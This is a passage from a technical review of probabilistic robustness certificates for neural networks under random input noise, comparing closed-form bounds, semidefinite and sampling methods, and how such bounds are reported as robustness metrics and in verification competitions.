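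This would address a weakness of the closed-form certificates, since Hoeffding's formula can fail badly when the noise is dependent. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer, and the number of intervals grows exponentially from layer to layer. With ten intervals per pixel, the first weighted sum over an MNIST image would already have 10⁷⁸⁴ combinations. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues have not yet implemented the method, so there are no measurements of how tight its bounds are.

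### Semidefinite relaxation

*Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* addresses the relaxation gap by replacing the two lines around each ReLU with quadratic conditions, rather than by dividing the problem. The conditions z ≥ y, z ≥ 0 and z² = yz exactly describe a ReLU with input y and output z. Further conditions link pairs of neurons in the same layer, whereas PROVEN's linear bounds treat each neuron separately.

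The method first chooses an ellipsoid that contains the noisy input with probability at least 1 − η. It then looks for a weighted combination of the quadratic conditions that proves the prediction is the same everywhere in the ellipsoid. Finding the weights is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve. If the search succeeds, the probability that noise changes the prediction is at most η.

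The relaxation can be tighter, but the ellipsoid loosens the bound in a new way because the proof counts every input outside it as a failure. For independent Gaussian noise on an MNIST image and η = 0.0001, the ellipsoid is a ball of radius 30.7σ, the same as for Euclidean certificates. The exact formula for a linear margin requires a distance of only 3.72σ.

The loss is larger if one knows only the mean and covariance of the noise. Chebyshev's inequality then gives a radius of σ√(n/η), which is 2,800σ here. For a linear margin, Cantelli's inequality uses the same information and requires a distance of only 100σ.

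Semidefinite programs also need a lot of memory. In Wang and Tsiotras's tests, the method ran out of memory on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 network and out of time on all the ACAS Xu cases. On toy networks with 5 or 16 inputs, it confirmed none of the 49 true claims, while PROVEN confirmed nine and BaB-prob and PV confirmed all 49.

### Keeping a formula after a split

Unlike PROVEN, these methods are only partly closed-form. PV and the method of Li and colleagues compute each box's probability in closed form but must search for the boxes. The method of Kofnov and colleagues has exact formulas for polynomial densities but must first find every polytope. The semidefinite method has a formula for the size of the ellipsoid and uses numerical optimisation for the rest. BaB-prob is closed-form only until the first split, when it needs the probability of several conditions holding at once.

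With only a few splits, the formula can still be usable. A failure within a branch requires g_L to be zero or negative and all the sign conditions to hold, so its probability is at most that of any one of these events. Hoeffding's inequality or the Gaussian formula can bound each event's probability. Adding up the smallest bound from each branch gives the overall bound.

In the 784-pixel version of the two-neuron network, splitting the second neuron leaves only one branch that can fail, and a failure there requires 2.5 − x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, where x₁ and x₂ are the averages of the two halves of the image. The weights of this linear function have a Euclidean norm of 1/14. For bounded noise and η = 0.0001, the split raises the ε that Hoeffding's inequality certifies from 2.16 to 8.15. For Gaussian noise, the formula certifies a σ of 9.4, close to the true limit of about 9.8. The formula needs no box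 here because the linear function is valid for every input in the branch.

Dividing η among more branches reduces the certified ε fairly little at first, as with the split among rival classes. Ten splits produce up to 1,024 branches, and giving each an equal share of η = 0.0001 reduces the certified ε by 24% if the linear functions stay the same.

A neuron is harder to handle when its value at the clean input is close to zero. Noise then often pushes it to either side of zero, so its sign condition gives no useful bound, and g_L must be clearly positive at the clean input in both branches. A deep network may have hundreds of open neurons, and ten splits would settle only a few of them. Wang and Tsiotras did not test a formula of this kind, so its usefulness for trained networks is unknown.

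## Guarantees obtained by sampling

Dividing a network into branches or boxes tightens the bounds but soon requires too much computation for large networks. Sampling avoids this problem because it only requires running the classifier on random noisy inputs, but its guarantee holds only with sampling confidence 1 − δ. On small MNIST networks, sampling has certified 7 to 64 times as much noise as PROVEN.

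### Counting failures

Draw N independent noise vectors, run the classifier on each noisy input, and suppose that the prediction never changes. If the failure probability were above η, the chance of such a result would be less than (1 − η)ᴺ, which is at most exp(−ηN). This is no more than δ if

N ≥ ln(1/δ)/η.

For η = δ = 0.0001, about 92,000 draws are enough. The draws must be independent, but the noise can have any distribution, with any dependence between pixels, and the classifier can be of any kind. The guarantee covers all rival classes at once, because each run shows whether the prediction changed.

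To pass this test reliably, a classifier must be much better than the certificate requires. If its true failure probability is 0.00001, a tenth of the tolerance, 92,000 draws still contain at least one failure 60% of the time. One can plan for this by allowing some failures and taking more draws, about 118,000 if one failure is allowed. The standard Clopper–Pearson interval (1934) applies to any number of failures. One must fix the number of draws in advance, because continuing to draw until the result looks good makes a false certificate more likely.

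No method can use many fewer draws without further knowledge of the classifier. One classifier may never fail, while an otherwise identical one fails on a set of noise vectors with probability just above η. With probability close to (1 − η)ᴺ, none of the N draws falls in that set, and the two classifiers look the same. Any method that certifies the first will then wrongly certify the second.

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* presents PROVERO, a black-box tool that tests whether the probability of a property failing is below a chosen threshold. It gave answers for networks on which ERAN, a worst-case verifier, was inconclusive.

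### Certifying the smallest margin

Anderson and Sojoudi look for the largest number r such that the margin is at least r with probability at least 1 − η. They replace this condition with N simpler ones, requiring the margin to be at least r on every sampled input. The solution is the smallest sampled margin. If it is not negative, the prediction holds against that rival with probability at least 1 − η. This conclusion has sampling confidence 1 − δ if

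N ≥ (2/η)(ln(1/δ) + 1).

For η = δ = 0.0001, this requires about 204,000 draws, more than twice as many as counting does, but it certifies the margin's size as well as its sign. If the smallest sampled margin is 2, the certificate still holds when a change to the network, such as rounding its weights, moves the margin by less than 2.

However, the extra draws are unnecessary. Let q be the largest value that the margin reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − η. The smallest sampled margin is too high only if all N margins lie above q, which has probability at most (1 − η)ᴺ, so the counting formula is sufficient here too. The larger number of draws comes from a general theorem that also covers optimization problems with many unknowns.

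The table compares the method with PROVEN for uniform noise at η = 0.001. With δ = 0.00001, sampling requires about 25,000 draws. Anderson and Sojoudi ran both methods on a laptop. Each value of ε is an average over ten images, with one randomly chosen rival class per image.

| MNIST network, ReLU | ε from PROVEN | ε from sampling | Time, PROVEN | Time, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×20 | 0.049 | 0.350 | 0.04 s | 77 s |
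| 2×1024 | 0.055 | 0.607 | 0.9 s | 214 s |
| 3×1024 | 0.035 | 0.645 | 22 s | 363 s |
| 4×1024 | 0.013 | 0.569 | 67 s | 535 s |

Among the wider networks, PROVEN's ε falls steeply with depth while the sampled ε stays near 0.6. This is further evidence that deeper networks are about as robust to noise as shallower ones and that the linear bounds worsen with depth. The largest ratio between the two ε values, 64, was for a four-layer tanh network. At η = 0.25, about 100 draws are enough, and sampling took 1.5 seconds on the four-layer ReLU network, while PROVEN took 55 seconds.

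Noise of 0.6 in either direction exceeds half the brightness range, so these values have little relevance to realistic images. The stated confidence is also slightly too high, because Anderson and Sojoudi use the full δ at every step of a bisection instead of dividing it among the steps.

In a second experiment, they tested linear classifiers, for which PROVEN has no relaxation gap. Sampling still certified more noise, but only 1.6 to 1.7 times as much at η = 0.001. PROVEN used Hoeffding's inequality in these tests. The sharper exponential bound for uniform noise would have multiplied its ε by √3 (about 1.73) and beaten sampling in all twelve cases they report. Sampling is also conservative, since it requires 25,000 draws without a failure to certify a failure probability of 1 in 1,000.

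### Estimated moments and rare failures

Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, try to certify very small failure probabilities from a few thousand draws. They consider classifiers that output a probability for each class. Let Z be the largest change that the noise causes in any of these probabilities, and let d be half the gap between the two highest probabilities at the clean input. The prediction cannot change while Z is below d. Markov's inequality then gives, for every t > 0,

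failure probability ≤ exp(−td) × (mean of exp(tZ)).

The proof of Hoeffding's inequality begins the same way, but its assumptions about the noise guarantee a limit on the mean. Here the mean is unknown, so Pautov and colleagues estimate it from 200 draws and choose the t that gives the smallest bound. They repeat this 30 times, for a total of 6,000 draws, and divide the largest of the 30 bounds by 0.9 as a safety margin.

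Their theorem bounds the chance that the result is still too small. The bound depends on C, the standard deviation of exp(tZ) divided by its mean. If C is 1, the chance is below 1 in 100 trillion. But C is unknown, and the theorem assumes that it is about 1. The theorem also treats t as fixed in advance, although the algorithm chooses t based on the samples.

The assumption does not hold when failures are rare and abrupt. Suppose the noise usually leaves the class probabilities unchanged but completely reverses the prediction once in 10,000 draws. There is a 55% chance that all 6,000 draws miss these failures, in which case every sampled Z is zero and the method reports a failure probability of practically zero. In this example, C is close to 100 once t is large, and the theorem's limit on the chance of error rises above 99%.

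Pautov and colleagues tested the method on image transformations with random settings, such as rotations by up to 10 degrees. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, they certified 64.6% of 500 images at η = 10⁻¹⁰, while 73.4% stayed correctly classified at every rotation on a test grid. For one combination of scaling and brightness changes on MNIST, however, they certified 13.4% of images, more than the 13.0% that passed every grid test. If both figures refer to the same 500 images, at least two certified images failed a grid test. Settings close to a failing one normally fail too, and their total probability should be far above 10⁻¹⁰.

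They attribute the advantage over counting to the additional information in the distribution of Z. With δ = 0.0001, counting would need 92 billion draws to certify η = 10⁻¹⁰. A certificate based on 6,000 draws therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption about the tail. Unlike an estimated moment, a proven Lipschitz constant can justify using so few draws, because it rules out abrupt failures.

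### Sampled ranges inside linear bounds

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* uses samples to reduce the relaxation gap. Its method, PT-LiRPA, draws random inputs uniformly from the box and records the smallest and largest value of each neuron. These sampled ranges are narrower than the guaranteed ones. PT-LiRPA uses them to place the lines around the ReLUs, then back-substitutes as CROWN does.

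Under the first of the paper's two guarantees, the linear bounds hold for at least a chosen share of the box, with a chosen sampling confidence. For uniform noise, the remaining share is an upper limit on the probability that the bounds fail. But this remaining share must be divided among all the neurons. With 2,048 neurons, a share of 99.99% and 99% confidence, the paper's formula requires about 250 million draws per neuron. Counting changed predictions directly would need 46,000 draws in total.

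The second guarantee is meant to cover every input in the box. PT-LiRPA widens each sampled range by a correction based on the spacing of the most extreme sampled values. The correction comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the smallest and largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows. The correction assumes that the neuron's values have a tail of a particular form and that the sample is large enough to reveal it.

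That assumption is doubtful for images. A first-layer neuron with equal weights on 784 pixels can move by 28ε‖w‖₂ in either direction within the box, but the most extreme of 350,000 uniform draws moves it by only about 2.7ε‖w‖₂. Its sampled range would need to be widened tenfold, whereas the average correction in a test on six MNIST networks was about 8% of the smallest sampled value. The final bounds can still be valid, because the last step takes the minimum of g_L over the whole box and the inputs to many ReLUs may never change sign there. In a check on one MNIST image, the output bounds contained the exact ranges for all ten classes.

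The table compares the reported results with PROVEN's. A "gain" is the certified ε divided by the worst-case radius from CROWN in the same set of experiments.

| Network | ε, PROVEN | ε, PT-LiRPA | Gain, PROVEN | Gain, PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2×1024, ReLU | 0.0556 | 0.0558 | 1.76 | 1.56 |
| MNIST 3×1024, ReLU | 0.0352 | 0.0665 | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| MNIST 4×1024, sigmoid | 0.0217 | 0.0551 | 1.22 | 2.79 |
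| CIFAR-10 5×2048, ReLU | 0.00264 | 0.00874 | 1.16 | 3.62 |
| CIFAR-10 7×1024, ReLU | 0.00209 | 0.00471 | 1.11 | 2.37 |

PT-LiRPA certified radii up to 3.3 times as large as PROVEN's, and its advantage was clearest on deeper networks. The comparison is imprecise because the PROVEN values come from its original paper, where CROWN's worst-case radii also differ, which suggests that the test images were different. On the two-layer ReLU network, PROVEN's gain over its own baseline is larger than PT-LiRPA's.

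PROVEN's values allow 1 noise draw in 10,000 to change the prediction, whereas PT-LiRPA's are worst-case radii that should hold for every perturbation, with 99% confidence that the certificate is correct. PT-LiRPA therefore gives the stronger certificate if its tail assumption holds. For random noise alone, plain sampling certifies a much larger ε. Anderson and Sojoudi obtained 0.607 for the two-layer network, although at the more lenient η = 0.001.

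### Language models and noise of unknown distribution

Many everyday disturbances have no known noise distribution. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) studies random changes to prompts that preserve their meaning, such as typing errors, invisible characters and different labels for the answer options. It uses three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on classification tasks where the first generated token gives the answer. The final layer is linear, so its margins have no relaxation gap. But the noise reaching that layer has passed through the rest of the model, and its distribution can only be estimated by sampling.

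Their certificates compare the clean margin g(x₀) with the random shift that the changes cause in it. Let b be the mean shift, v its variance and c its largest possible size. In the simplest case, the failure probability is at most η if g(x₀) + b is at least one of these thresholds:

- c√(2 ln(1/η)), from Hoeffding's inequality;
- h + √(h² + 2v ln(1/η)) with h = (2/3)c ln(1/η), from Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance;
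- √(v/η), from Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the mean and variance.

The mean shift matters most when it is negative, because the noise then lowers the margin on average. Zhou and colleagues reduce the shift by fitting a correction to the scores, a step they call debiasing.

The Hoeffding and Bernstein thresholds add nothing at the tolerance used, η = 0.1, where Hoeffding's is 2.15c and Bernstein's is at least 3.07c. Since b cannot exceed c, a prompt that passes either test has a clean margin of at least 1.15c, so no shift of size c or less can change its prediction. The thresholds are this large because the tests treat the shift as a single variable rather than a sum of independent terms that could cancel. Chebyshev's threshold can be more useful, because the standard deviation of the shift may be much smaller than c.

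For changes in prompt format, Chebyshev's inequality certified 8% to 9% of test prompts, depending on the model, and Hoeffding's certified 0% to 4%. After debiasing, Chebyshev's certified 17% to 56% and Hoeffding's 7% to 27%. Certified prompts kept an accuracy of nearly 100% when Zhou and colleagues tested them on further random changes.

These certificates are only estimates because the formulas treat sampled quantities as exact. Zhou and colleagues generated at most 200 altered versions of each prompt and used half of them to estimate the range of the noise. Counting errors in the same data would have given a real guarantee. At η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that requires only 47 altered prompts without an error.

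Certificates for single prompts can also be extended to new prompts from the same source. The resulting guarantee is 1 − η times the certified share of a held-out sample, after subtracting an allowance for sampling error from that share. With 30 held-out prompts and 95% confidence, this allowance is 25 percentage points, which helps explain why many of the reported guarantees are close to zero.

Random format changes reduced Llama's accuracy by an average of 26% on tasks that Zhou and colleagues had chosen partly because the changes hurt performance. They attribute the contrast with Sutton and colleagues' high-dimensional results to the models' internal representations, which vary mainly along four or five directions in each task. With so few directions, random effects have little chance to cancel out.

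### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also runs a classifier on noisy inputs, but it protects a modified classifier against perturbations chosen by an attacker. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define a smoothed classifier that returns the class the original one predicts most often under Gaussian noise. If the most common class has probability at least p_A and every other class has probability at most p_B, with p_A ≥ p_B, no perturbation of Euclidean length below R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) changes the smoothed prediction, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Setting p_B to 1 − p_A simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Cohen and colleagues compute p_A from the counts of sampled predictions, usually with 100,000 draws per image and δ = 0.001, which took 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph. Even if all these draws agree,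 the certified radius is only about 3.8σ. The same p_A also gives an ordinary sampling certificate for random noise, because if the original classifier's clean prediction is the most common class, noise changes that prediction with probability at most 1 − p_A. The radius R applies only to the smoothed classifier, and an attacker may still fool the original one with a much smaller perturbation.

### Choosing between a formula and samples

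Formulas have their clearest advantage over sampling when η is very small. The table uses the earlier linear score with 784 equal weights and a clean margin of 0.5. For sampling, it sets δ to 0.0001.

| Tolerated failure probability η | Draws needed without a failure | ε certified by Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 922 | 0.1647 |
| 0.0001 | 92,000 | 0.1164 |
| 0.000001 | 9.2 million | 0.0951 |
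| 10⁻¹⁰ | 92 billion | 0.0736 |

Reducing η by a factor of 100 million multiplies the number of draws by 100 million but only slightly more than halves the certified ε.

Formulas also have an advantage when many certificates are needed. Certifying 10,000 images by sampling at η = 0.0001 with a total error probability of 0.0001 requires dividing δ among the images, which raises the number of draws per image to about 184,000 and the total to 1.8 billion. Using δ = 0.0001 for each image would halve the number of draws, but up to 100 in a million such certificates could be false on average. A formula adds no such errors, however many times it is used. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes certificates for randomized smoothing that need fewer samples, using one per test input after a calibration stage, but their guarantee holds only on average over test inputs, not for each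 input separately.

Sampling is usually better for large networks at moderate values of η. It has no relaxation gap, and the number of draws does not depend on the size of the network, although each run takes longer on a larger network.

Sampling is also the only option when the network's weights are secret or the noise has no usable description. For example, repeated photographs of a still scene provide samples of a camera's noise without a model of it. The samples must still be independent and representative of the noise in actual use. If a sensor is noisier when hot, a guarantee based on samples taken while it was cold does not apply once it heats up.

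The two approaches can also be used in sequence, with the closed-form bound evaluated on every input first and sampling used only where the bound fails to certify. This limits both the number of runs and the number of certificates that carry a sampling error. For a network with a proven Lipschitz constant, the Gaussian concentration bound combines the two approaches more closely. In the earlier example, 100 noisy runs were enough for a certificate that would take about 115,000 runs by counting.

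## Reporting the bounds as a robustness metric

The guarantees so far mostly cover one input at a time, whereas a published robustness score usually summarises a whole test set. The same certificates can yield several scores, which can rank two models in opposite orders.

### Four scores from the same certificates

Suppose the test set has M images with known labels. For image i, let B_i(ε) be the certified bound on the failure probability at noise level ε, added up over all rival classes and capped at 1. For Gaussian noise, σ takes the place of ε. One can then publish any of the following:

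- the failure bound B_i(ε) at a fixed noise level, for one image or averaged over several;
- the largest certified noise level ε_i(η), which is the largest ε found for which B_i(ε) ≤ η;
- the certified share S(ε, η), which is the number of images that the model classifies correctly and for which B_i(ε) ≤ η, divided by M;
- the certified noisy accuracy A(ε) = (1/M) Σ (1 − B_i(ε)), where the sum runs over the correctly classified images only.

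A(ε) is a guaranteed lower bound on the model's average accuracy under noise on these M images, because misclassified images add nothing to it. A(ε) is at least (1 − η) × S(ε, η), since each image in the certified share contributes at least 1 − η.

The next table gives invented values for two binary linear classifiers, using Hoeffding's inequality and η = 0.0001. For a linear score, the failure bound at noise level ε is η^((ε_i/ε)²), where ε_i is the largest certified noise level, so ε_i determines the bound at every other level.

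| Image | Model A: largest ε | Model A: failure bound at ε = 0.10 | Model B: largest ε | Model B: failure bound at ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.0015% | 0.30 | 10⁻³⁶ |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.0015% | 0.30 | 10⁻³⁶ |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.0015% | 0.09 | 0.058% |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.0015% | 0.09 | 0.058% |
| 5 | Misclassified | – | 0.09 | 0.058% |

Each model wins on two of the four scores.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Better model |
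|---|---|---|---|
| Average failure bound at ε = 0.10, correctly classified images | 0.0015% | 0.035% | A |
| Average largest ε, counting the misclassified image as 0 | 0.088 | 0.174 | B |
| Certified share at ε = 0.10 | 80% | 40% | A |
| Certified noisy accuracy at ε = 0.10 | 79.99% | 99.96% | B |

The certified share can depend heavily on the tolerance η. Relaxing η from 0.0001 to 0.001 raises Model B's share from 40% to 100% and leaves Model A's at 80%.

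PROVEN's tables report the largest certified ε averaged over images, so a few very robust images can dominate the result. Model B's average is 0.174, but at that noise level the failure bound for three of its five images is 8.5%, which is 850 times the tolerance. Plotting the share of images certified at each ε avoids this problem, as does reporting a single quantile, such as the noise level certified for 90% of images.

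The treatment of misclassified images can also change a ranking. PRBench calculates its scores over correctly classified images only, because Zhang and colleagues do not regard keeping a wrong prediction under noise as meaningful robustness. But a model can then score higher by getting difficult images wrong. At noise size 0.03, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept more of its correct predictions than the ordinarily trained one (99.63% compared with 97.64%). Counting misclassified images as failures reverses the order, with 83.5% for the adversarially trained model and 92.6% for the ordinarily trained one.

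PRBench appears to use this second convention when it compares training and test images. It reports that the adversarially trained network's average is 11.4 percentage points higher on training images than on test images, which would be impossible if the test average were 99.63%.

### What "99.99%" refers to

Weng and colleagues describe one of their main results misleadingly. They write that, for a small MNIST network, PROVEN guarantees "at least 99.99% of the ϵ computed", and give 0.03828 as an example, compared with 0.02236 from the worst-case certificate. A reader could take this to mean that nearly all of the distance 0.03828 is safe against every perturbation, or that 99.99% of the computed values are correct.

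Neither reading follows from the theorem. The percentage refers to random noise draws at a given image, so an attacker may still succeed with a perturbation larger than the worst-case radius. The bound is valid for every image if its assumptions hold. The guarantee applies to each image's own ε, not to 0.03828, which is an average over ten images.

The same passage gives the loss of confidence as η = 10⁻². This is correct only as a percentage, since the probability is 10⁻⁴.

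### What makes a score a certificate

A score is certified only if the noise distribution is fully specified, including its mean and size, and its coordinates are either independent or have a stated covariance matrix. The bound must cover every rival class. For Gaussian noise, it must also account for the probability that the noisy input falls outside the box where the linear bounds hold. PROVEN's published values appear not to meet these conditions.

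Rounding errors in computer arithmetic affect both the calculation of the bound and the margin that the deployed network computes. Rounding every intermediate result in the unfavourable direction keeps errors in the calculation from making the bound too optimistic. If the error in the network's margin is at most ρ, replacing μ_L with μ_L − ρ in the formula accounts for it.

Such errors led to a rule change at VNN-COMP, an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so in principle one program could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to meet the limits exactly. A counterexample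 whose output met the required condition only to within 0.0001 no longer counted against another program's proof. The organisers acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

A claim about new images also needs a margin of error for the test set. If the test images are independent draws from the same source as the new ones, Hoeffding's inequality shows with sampling confidence 1 − δ that the certified share for the whole source is at least

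S(ε, η) − √(ln(1/δ)/(2M)).

At 95% confidence, the deduction is 39 percentage points for 10 images, 12 points for 100 and 1.2 points for 10,000. The deduction also works for A(ε), because each image contributes a value between 0 and 1. The deduction does not work if the publisher used the test images to train the model or choose the noise level. Anyone who tests several models or noise levels and publishes the best result must divide δ among all those tested.

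The average largest ε also varies with the choice of images. For the five-layer CIFAR-10 network, Weng and colleagues found that averages over ten randomly chosen images had a standard deviation of 0.00025, or about 9% of the mean. With 100 images, it fell to about 2%. Averages over ten images therefore cannot reliably distinguish models whose certified noise levels differ by only a few percent, unless the models are tested on the same images.

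A complete claim might read: "Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the noise is independent and uniform between −0.02 and 0.02, without clipping. With 95% confidence, for at least 78.7% of images from this source, the model's prediction is correct and the noise has at most a 0.0001 probability of changing it to any other class. This is based on 10,000 test images, 80% of which met this standard."

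### Robust models and models that are easy to verify

A higher certified score can mean that a model is more robust, or only that its bounds are tighter. Rewriting a network can change its certified score even if its output stays the same. For a linear score with 784 inputs, weights of 1/784 each and a clean margin of 0.5, Hoeffding's inequality certifies an ε of 3.26 at η = 0.0001.

Now let v be the change in the score caused by noise, and compute it as ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v). This expression always equals v, so the new network gives the same score for every input. But linear bounds treat the two ReLUs separately and must allow for errors in both. The lower function becomes

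g_L = 0.5 − ε/2 + (α + 1/2)v,

where α is the slope of the lower line for the first ReLU. Even with the best slope, α = 0, the certified ε falls to 0.86. One of the competition's benchmarks, ReluSplitter, exploits the same effect. Ladner and colleagues describe how it turns a network into an equivalent one whose properties are harder to verify.

The effect can also reverse a ranking, giving the less robust of two classifiers the larger probabilistic certificate. The earlier 784-pixel network with two hidden neurons has a certified ε of 2.16, compared with 3.26 for the linear score. But under uniform noise, the network's failure probability stays below 1 in 10,000 up to an ε of about 17, compared with about 6.5 for the linear score. The network also withstands chosen perturbations better, with a worst-case radius of 1.25 compared with 0.5.

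The same ambiguity remains for trained networks, even with much stronger verification. The competition report gives results for two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, trained to resist chosen perturbations of up to 2/255 per pixel. The verifier α,β-CROWN had a time limit of 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Certified share | Undecided | Possible range of the true share |
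|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven layers | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| Seven layers, wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |

The narrower network has the higher certified share, but the wider one could be more robust if most of its undecided images are safe. These certificates are worst-case, but the same reasoning applies to probabilistic ones. Closed-form bounds worsen the problem because they leave more cases undecided than a search that splits neurons.

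Showing that one model is more robust than another requires its certified score to exceed an upper limit on the other model's true score. Sampling can provide this limit. One runs the second model on noisy copies of each test image, finds the share of images whose failure probability is clearly above η, and subtracts it from 100%. Publishing a model's upper limit next to its certified score also shows how much of a low score could be due to loose bounds.

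### Arguments for and against the metric

The main advantages of a closed-form score are that it takes little compute, even for very small η, and that it is repeatable. There is no random seed, so two laboratories with the same weights and code should get the same result apart from rounding.

Accuracy under attack is less stable than a certified score. Mu and Lim (2025) point out in *Get Global Guarantees* that it gives only an upper limit on worst-case robustness and depends on the attack used, so a better attack can lower it later. A valid certified score never overstates robustness, so later work can improve it but not refute it.

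The strongest objection to this metric is that a classifier can score well under random noise and still be vulnerable to an attacker. Reporting the worst-case certificate alongside the score would help, and would take little extra computation because both use the same linear bounds.

The other main objection is that the score depends on an assumed distribution, which real noise may not follow. The ranking of models can also change with the noise level. With misclassified images counted as failures, PRBench's ordinarily trained ResNet-18 scored higher than the adversarially trained one at noise size 0.03, but at 0.12 it scored 44.6% and the adversarially trained one scored 79.5%. The type of noise matters too, as the earlier comparison of uniform and Gaussian noise showed.

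A publisher who can choose the noise distribution, ε and η can pick a combination that favors its model. Fixing these choices before anyone calculates a score would prevent this. In engineering uses, measurements of the sensor should determine the noise distribution.

### Measures for a whole dataset

Several proposals define robustness for a source of inputs from the start, instead of combining scores for individual images. Mangal and colleagues draw two inputs, x and x′, at random from the source. Writing r for a chosen distance and k for a chosen rate of change, they require that

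P[‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r] ≥ 1 − η.

Under this condition, the outputs for two nearby inputs rarely differ by more than k times the distance between the inputs. The condition covers typical inputs beyond the test set and needs no separate noise model. But it requires a distribution for the inputs themselves, which is harder to specify than one for sensor noise. It also limits changes in the scores rather than the prediction, so two inputs on opposite sides of the decision boundary can satisfy it.

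To check the condition, Mangal and colleagues propose placing two copies of the network side by side, so that one input to the combined network represents a pair. A backward analysis finds regions that contain every pair violating the condition. The method then estimates the probability of a violation from random samples of these regions, weighted by their likelihood under the input distribution. The 2019 paper presents no experiments. As described, the final step compares the estimate with η without allowing for sampling error, so the result is not a certificate.

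Mu and Lim propose *tower robustness*, the probability that a model correctly classifies an image drawn at random and then perturbed at random within a fixed distance. The name comes from the tower law, a rule for calculating an average in stages. Tower robustness is the average accuracy under noise for the whole source, so for uniform noise in a box, A(ε) minus the deduction for the test set is a lower limit on it. Calculating this limit doesn't require running the model on noisy images.

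Mu and Lim use sampling instead. For each image, a statistical test checks whether the failure probability is at most η, with a chance of at most δ of a wrong result. If q is the share of images from the source that would pass, their lower limit on tower robustness is

(1 − η)(q − δ)/(1 + δ).

The limit is valid but lower than necessary because the derivation has a sign error. The denominator should be 1 − δ. With Mu and Lim's default values, η = δ = 0.1, their formula cannot exceed 73.6% even if every image passes, while the corrected one can reach 90%. They estimate q from 10,000 test images, which requires a further deduction of about 1.2 points at 95% confidence.

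A simpler method would be to perturb each of the 10,000 images once and count the correct predictions. This estimates tower robustness directly, and subtracting the same 1.2 points gives a lower limit. The per-image test is useful only if one also wants to know how failures are distributed across images.

Mu and Lim's approach has an advantage over scores that count the images below a chosen tolerance. A looser tolerance can inflate such a score, but in their experiments, stricter values of η and δ raised the lower limit. Because each limit refers to the same quantity, they could compare models tested with different settings.

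The evaluation covered existing networks from six training methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, a network trained with CVaR, which concentrates on the noise draws with the largest errors, had the highest lower bound, at above 90.6%. Training on adversarial examples gave slightly more than 80%. In PRBench, however, almost none of a CVaR-trained network's predictions survived the strongest attacks, so the method that ranks highest on this measure can offer very little protection against an attacker.

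Another of the six methods, Small-Box, is designed to produce networks with worst-case certificates, but its network had one of the lowest limits. This supports the distinction between robustness and ease of verification, although lower accuracy may explain part of the result because tower robustness also includes errors on clean images.

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, measure the size of a model's errors instead of the number of changed predictions. For Gaussian noise with a given σ, they look for the smallest θ such that the average error over a dataset stays below θ with a chosen probability (95% in their experiments). For classifiers, the error is the Brier score, which is half the squared distance between the predicted class probabilities and the correct answer. Their method needs only the model's outputs. It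 estimates θ by repeatedly adding noise, so it provides no certificate.

The 95% refers to draws of noise for the whole dataset. With independent noise on 1,000 images, the average error varies little between draws, so θ is close to the mean error and gives little information about rare failures. It still limits the number of wrong predictions, because a misclassified image has a Brier score of at least 1/4. Whenever the average stays below θ, the share of misclassified images is therefore at most 4θ. On MNIST, the score without noise was 0.0137, and θ reached twice that value at σ ≈ 0.15, in units of each pixel's standard deviation. At most about 11% of the noisy images were therefore misclassified in a typical draw, and the true share may have been much smaller.

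Levene and Harris also plot θ against σ, fit an S-shaped curve and compare the curves for five datasets. Their overall index removes the vertical scale of each curve, so it compares only the curves' shapes and is a poor guide to how much noise a model tolerates. The model for cancer death rates ranks first, although its θ reaches twice the original error at σ = 0.055, sooner than for any other dataset. The heart-disease model ranks fourth, although its θ had not quite doubled even at σ = 1.

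### Verification competitions

VNN-COMP 2026 had no category for probabilistic certificates. Under its rules, entrants earn 10 points for proving that a property holds for every allowed input or for finding a valid counterexample, and lose 150 points for a wrong answer. A property specifies ranges of inputs and the required outputs, but not a noise distribution or a tolerated failure probability.

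This also applies to the benchmarks closest to regulated uses. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft components, and noted that safety-critical aircraft functions need approval from certification authorities. The robustness properties in that benchmark must hold for every perturbation within the stated limits.

Two of the participating programs, NNV and n2v, can give probabilistic guarantees using conformal prediction, a sampling method that uses results on earlier cases to set limits for new ones. A third, SobolBox, sometimes reports that a property holds after a search that gives high confidence but no proof. Such an answer earns the same score as a full proof unless a valid counterexample refutes it. On average, a program gains points by answering "holds" if more than 15 out of 16 such answers go unrefuted.

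Entrants in a category for probabilistic certificates could adapt existing software. The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, builds on CROWN and already computes the linear bounds that PROVEN's formulas use. The organisers would have to specify a noise distribution and a tolerance for each test case, and decide how to check a claimed probability when no exact value is available.
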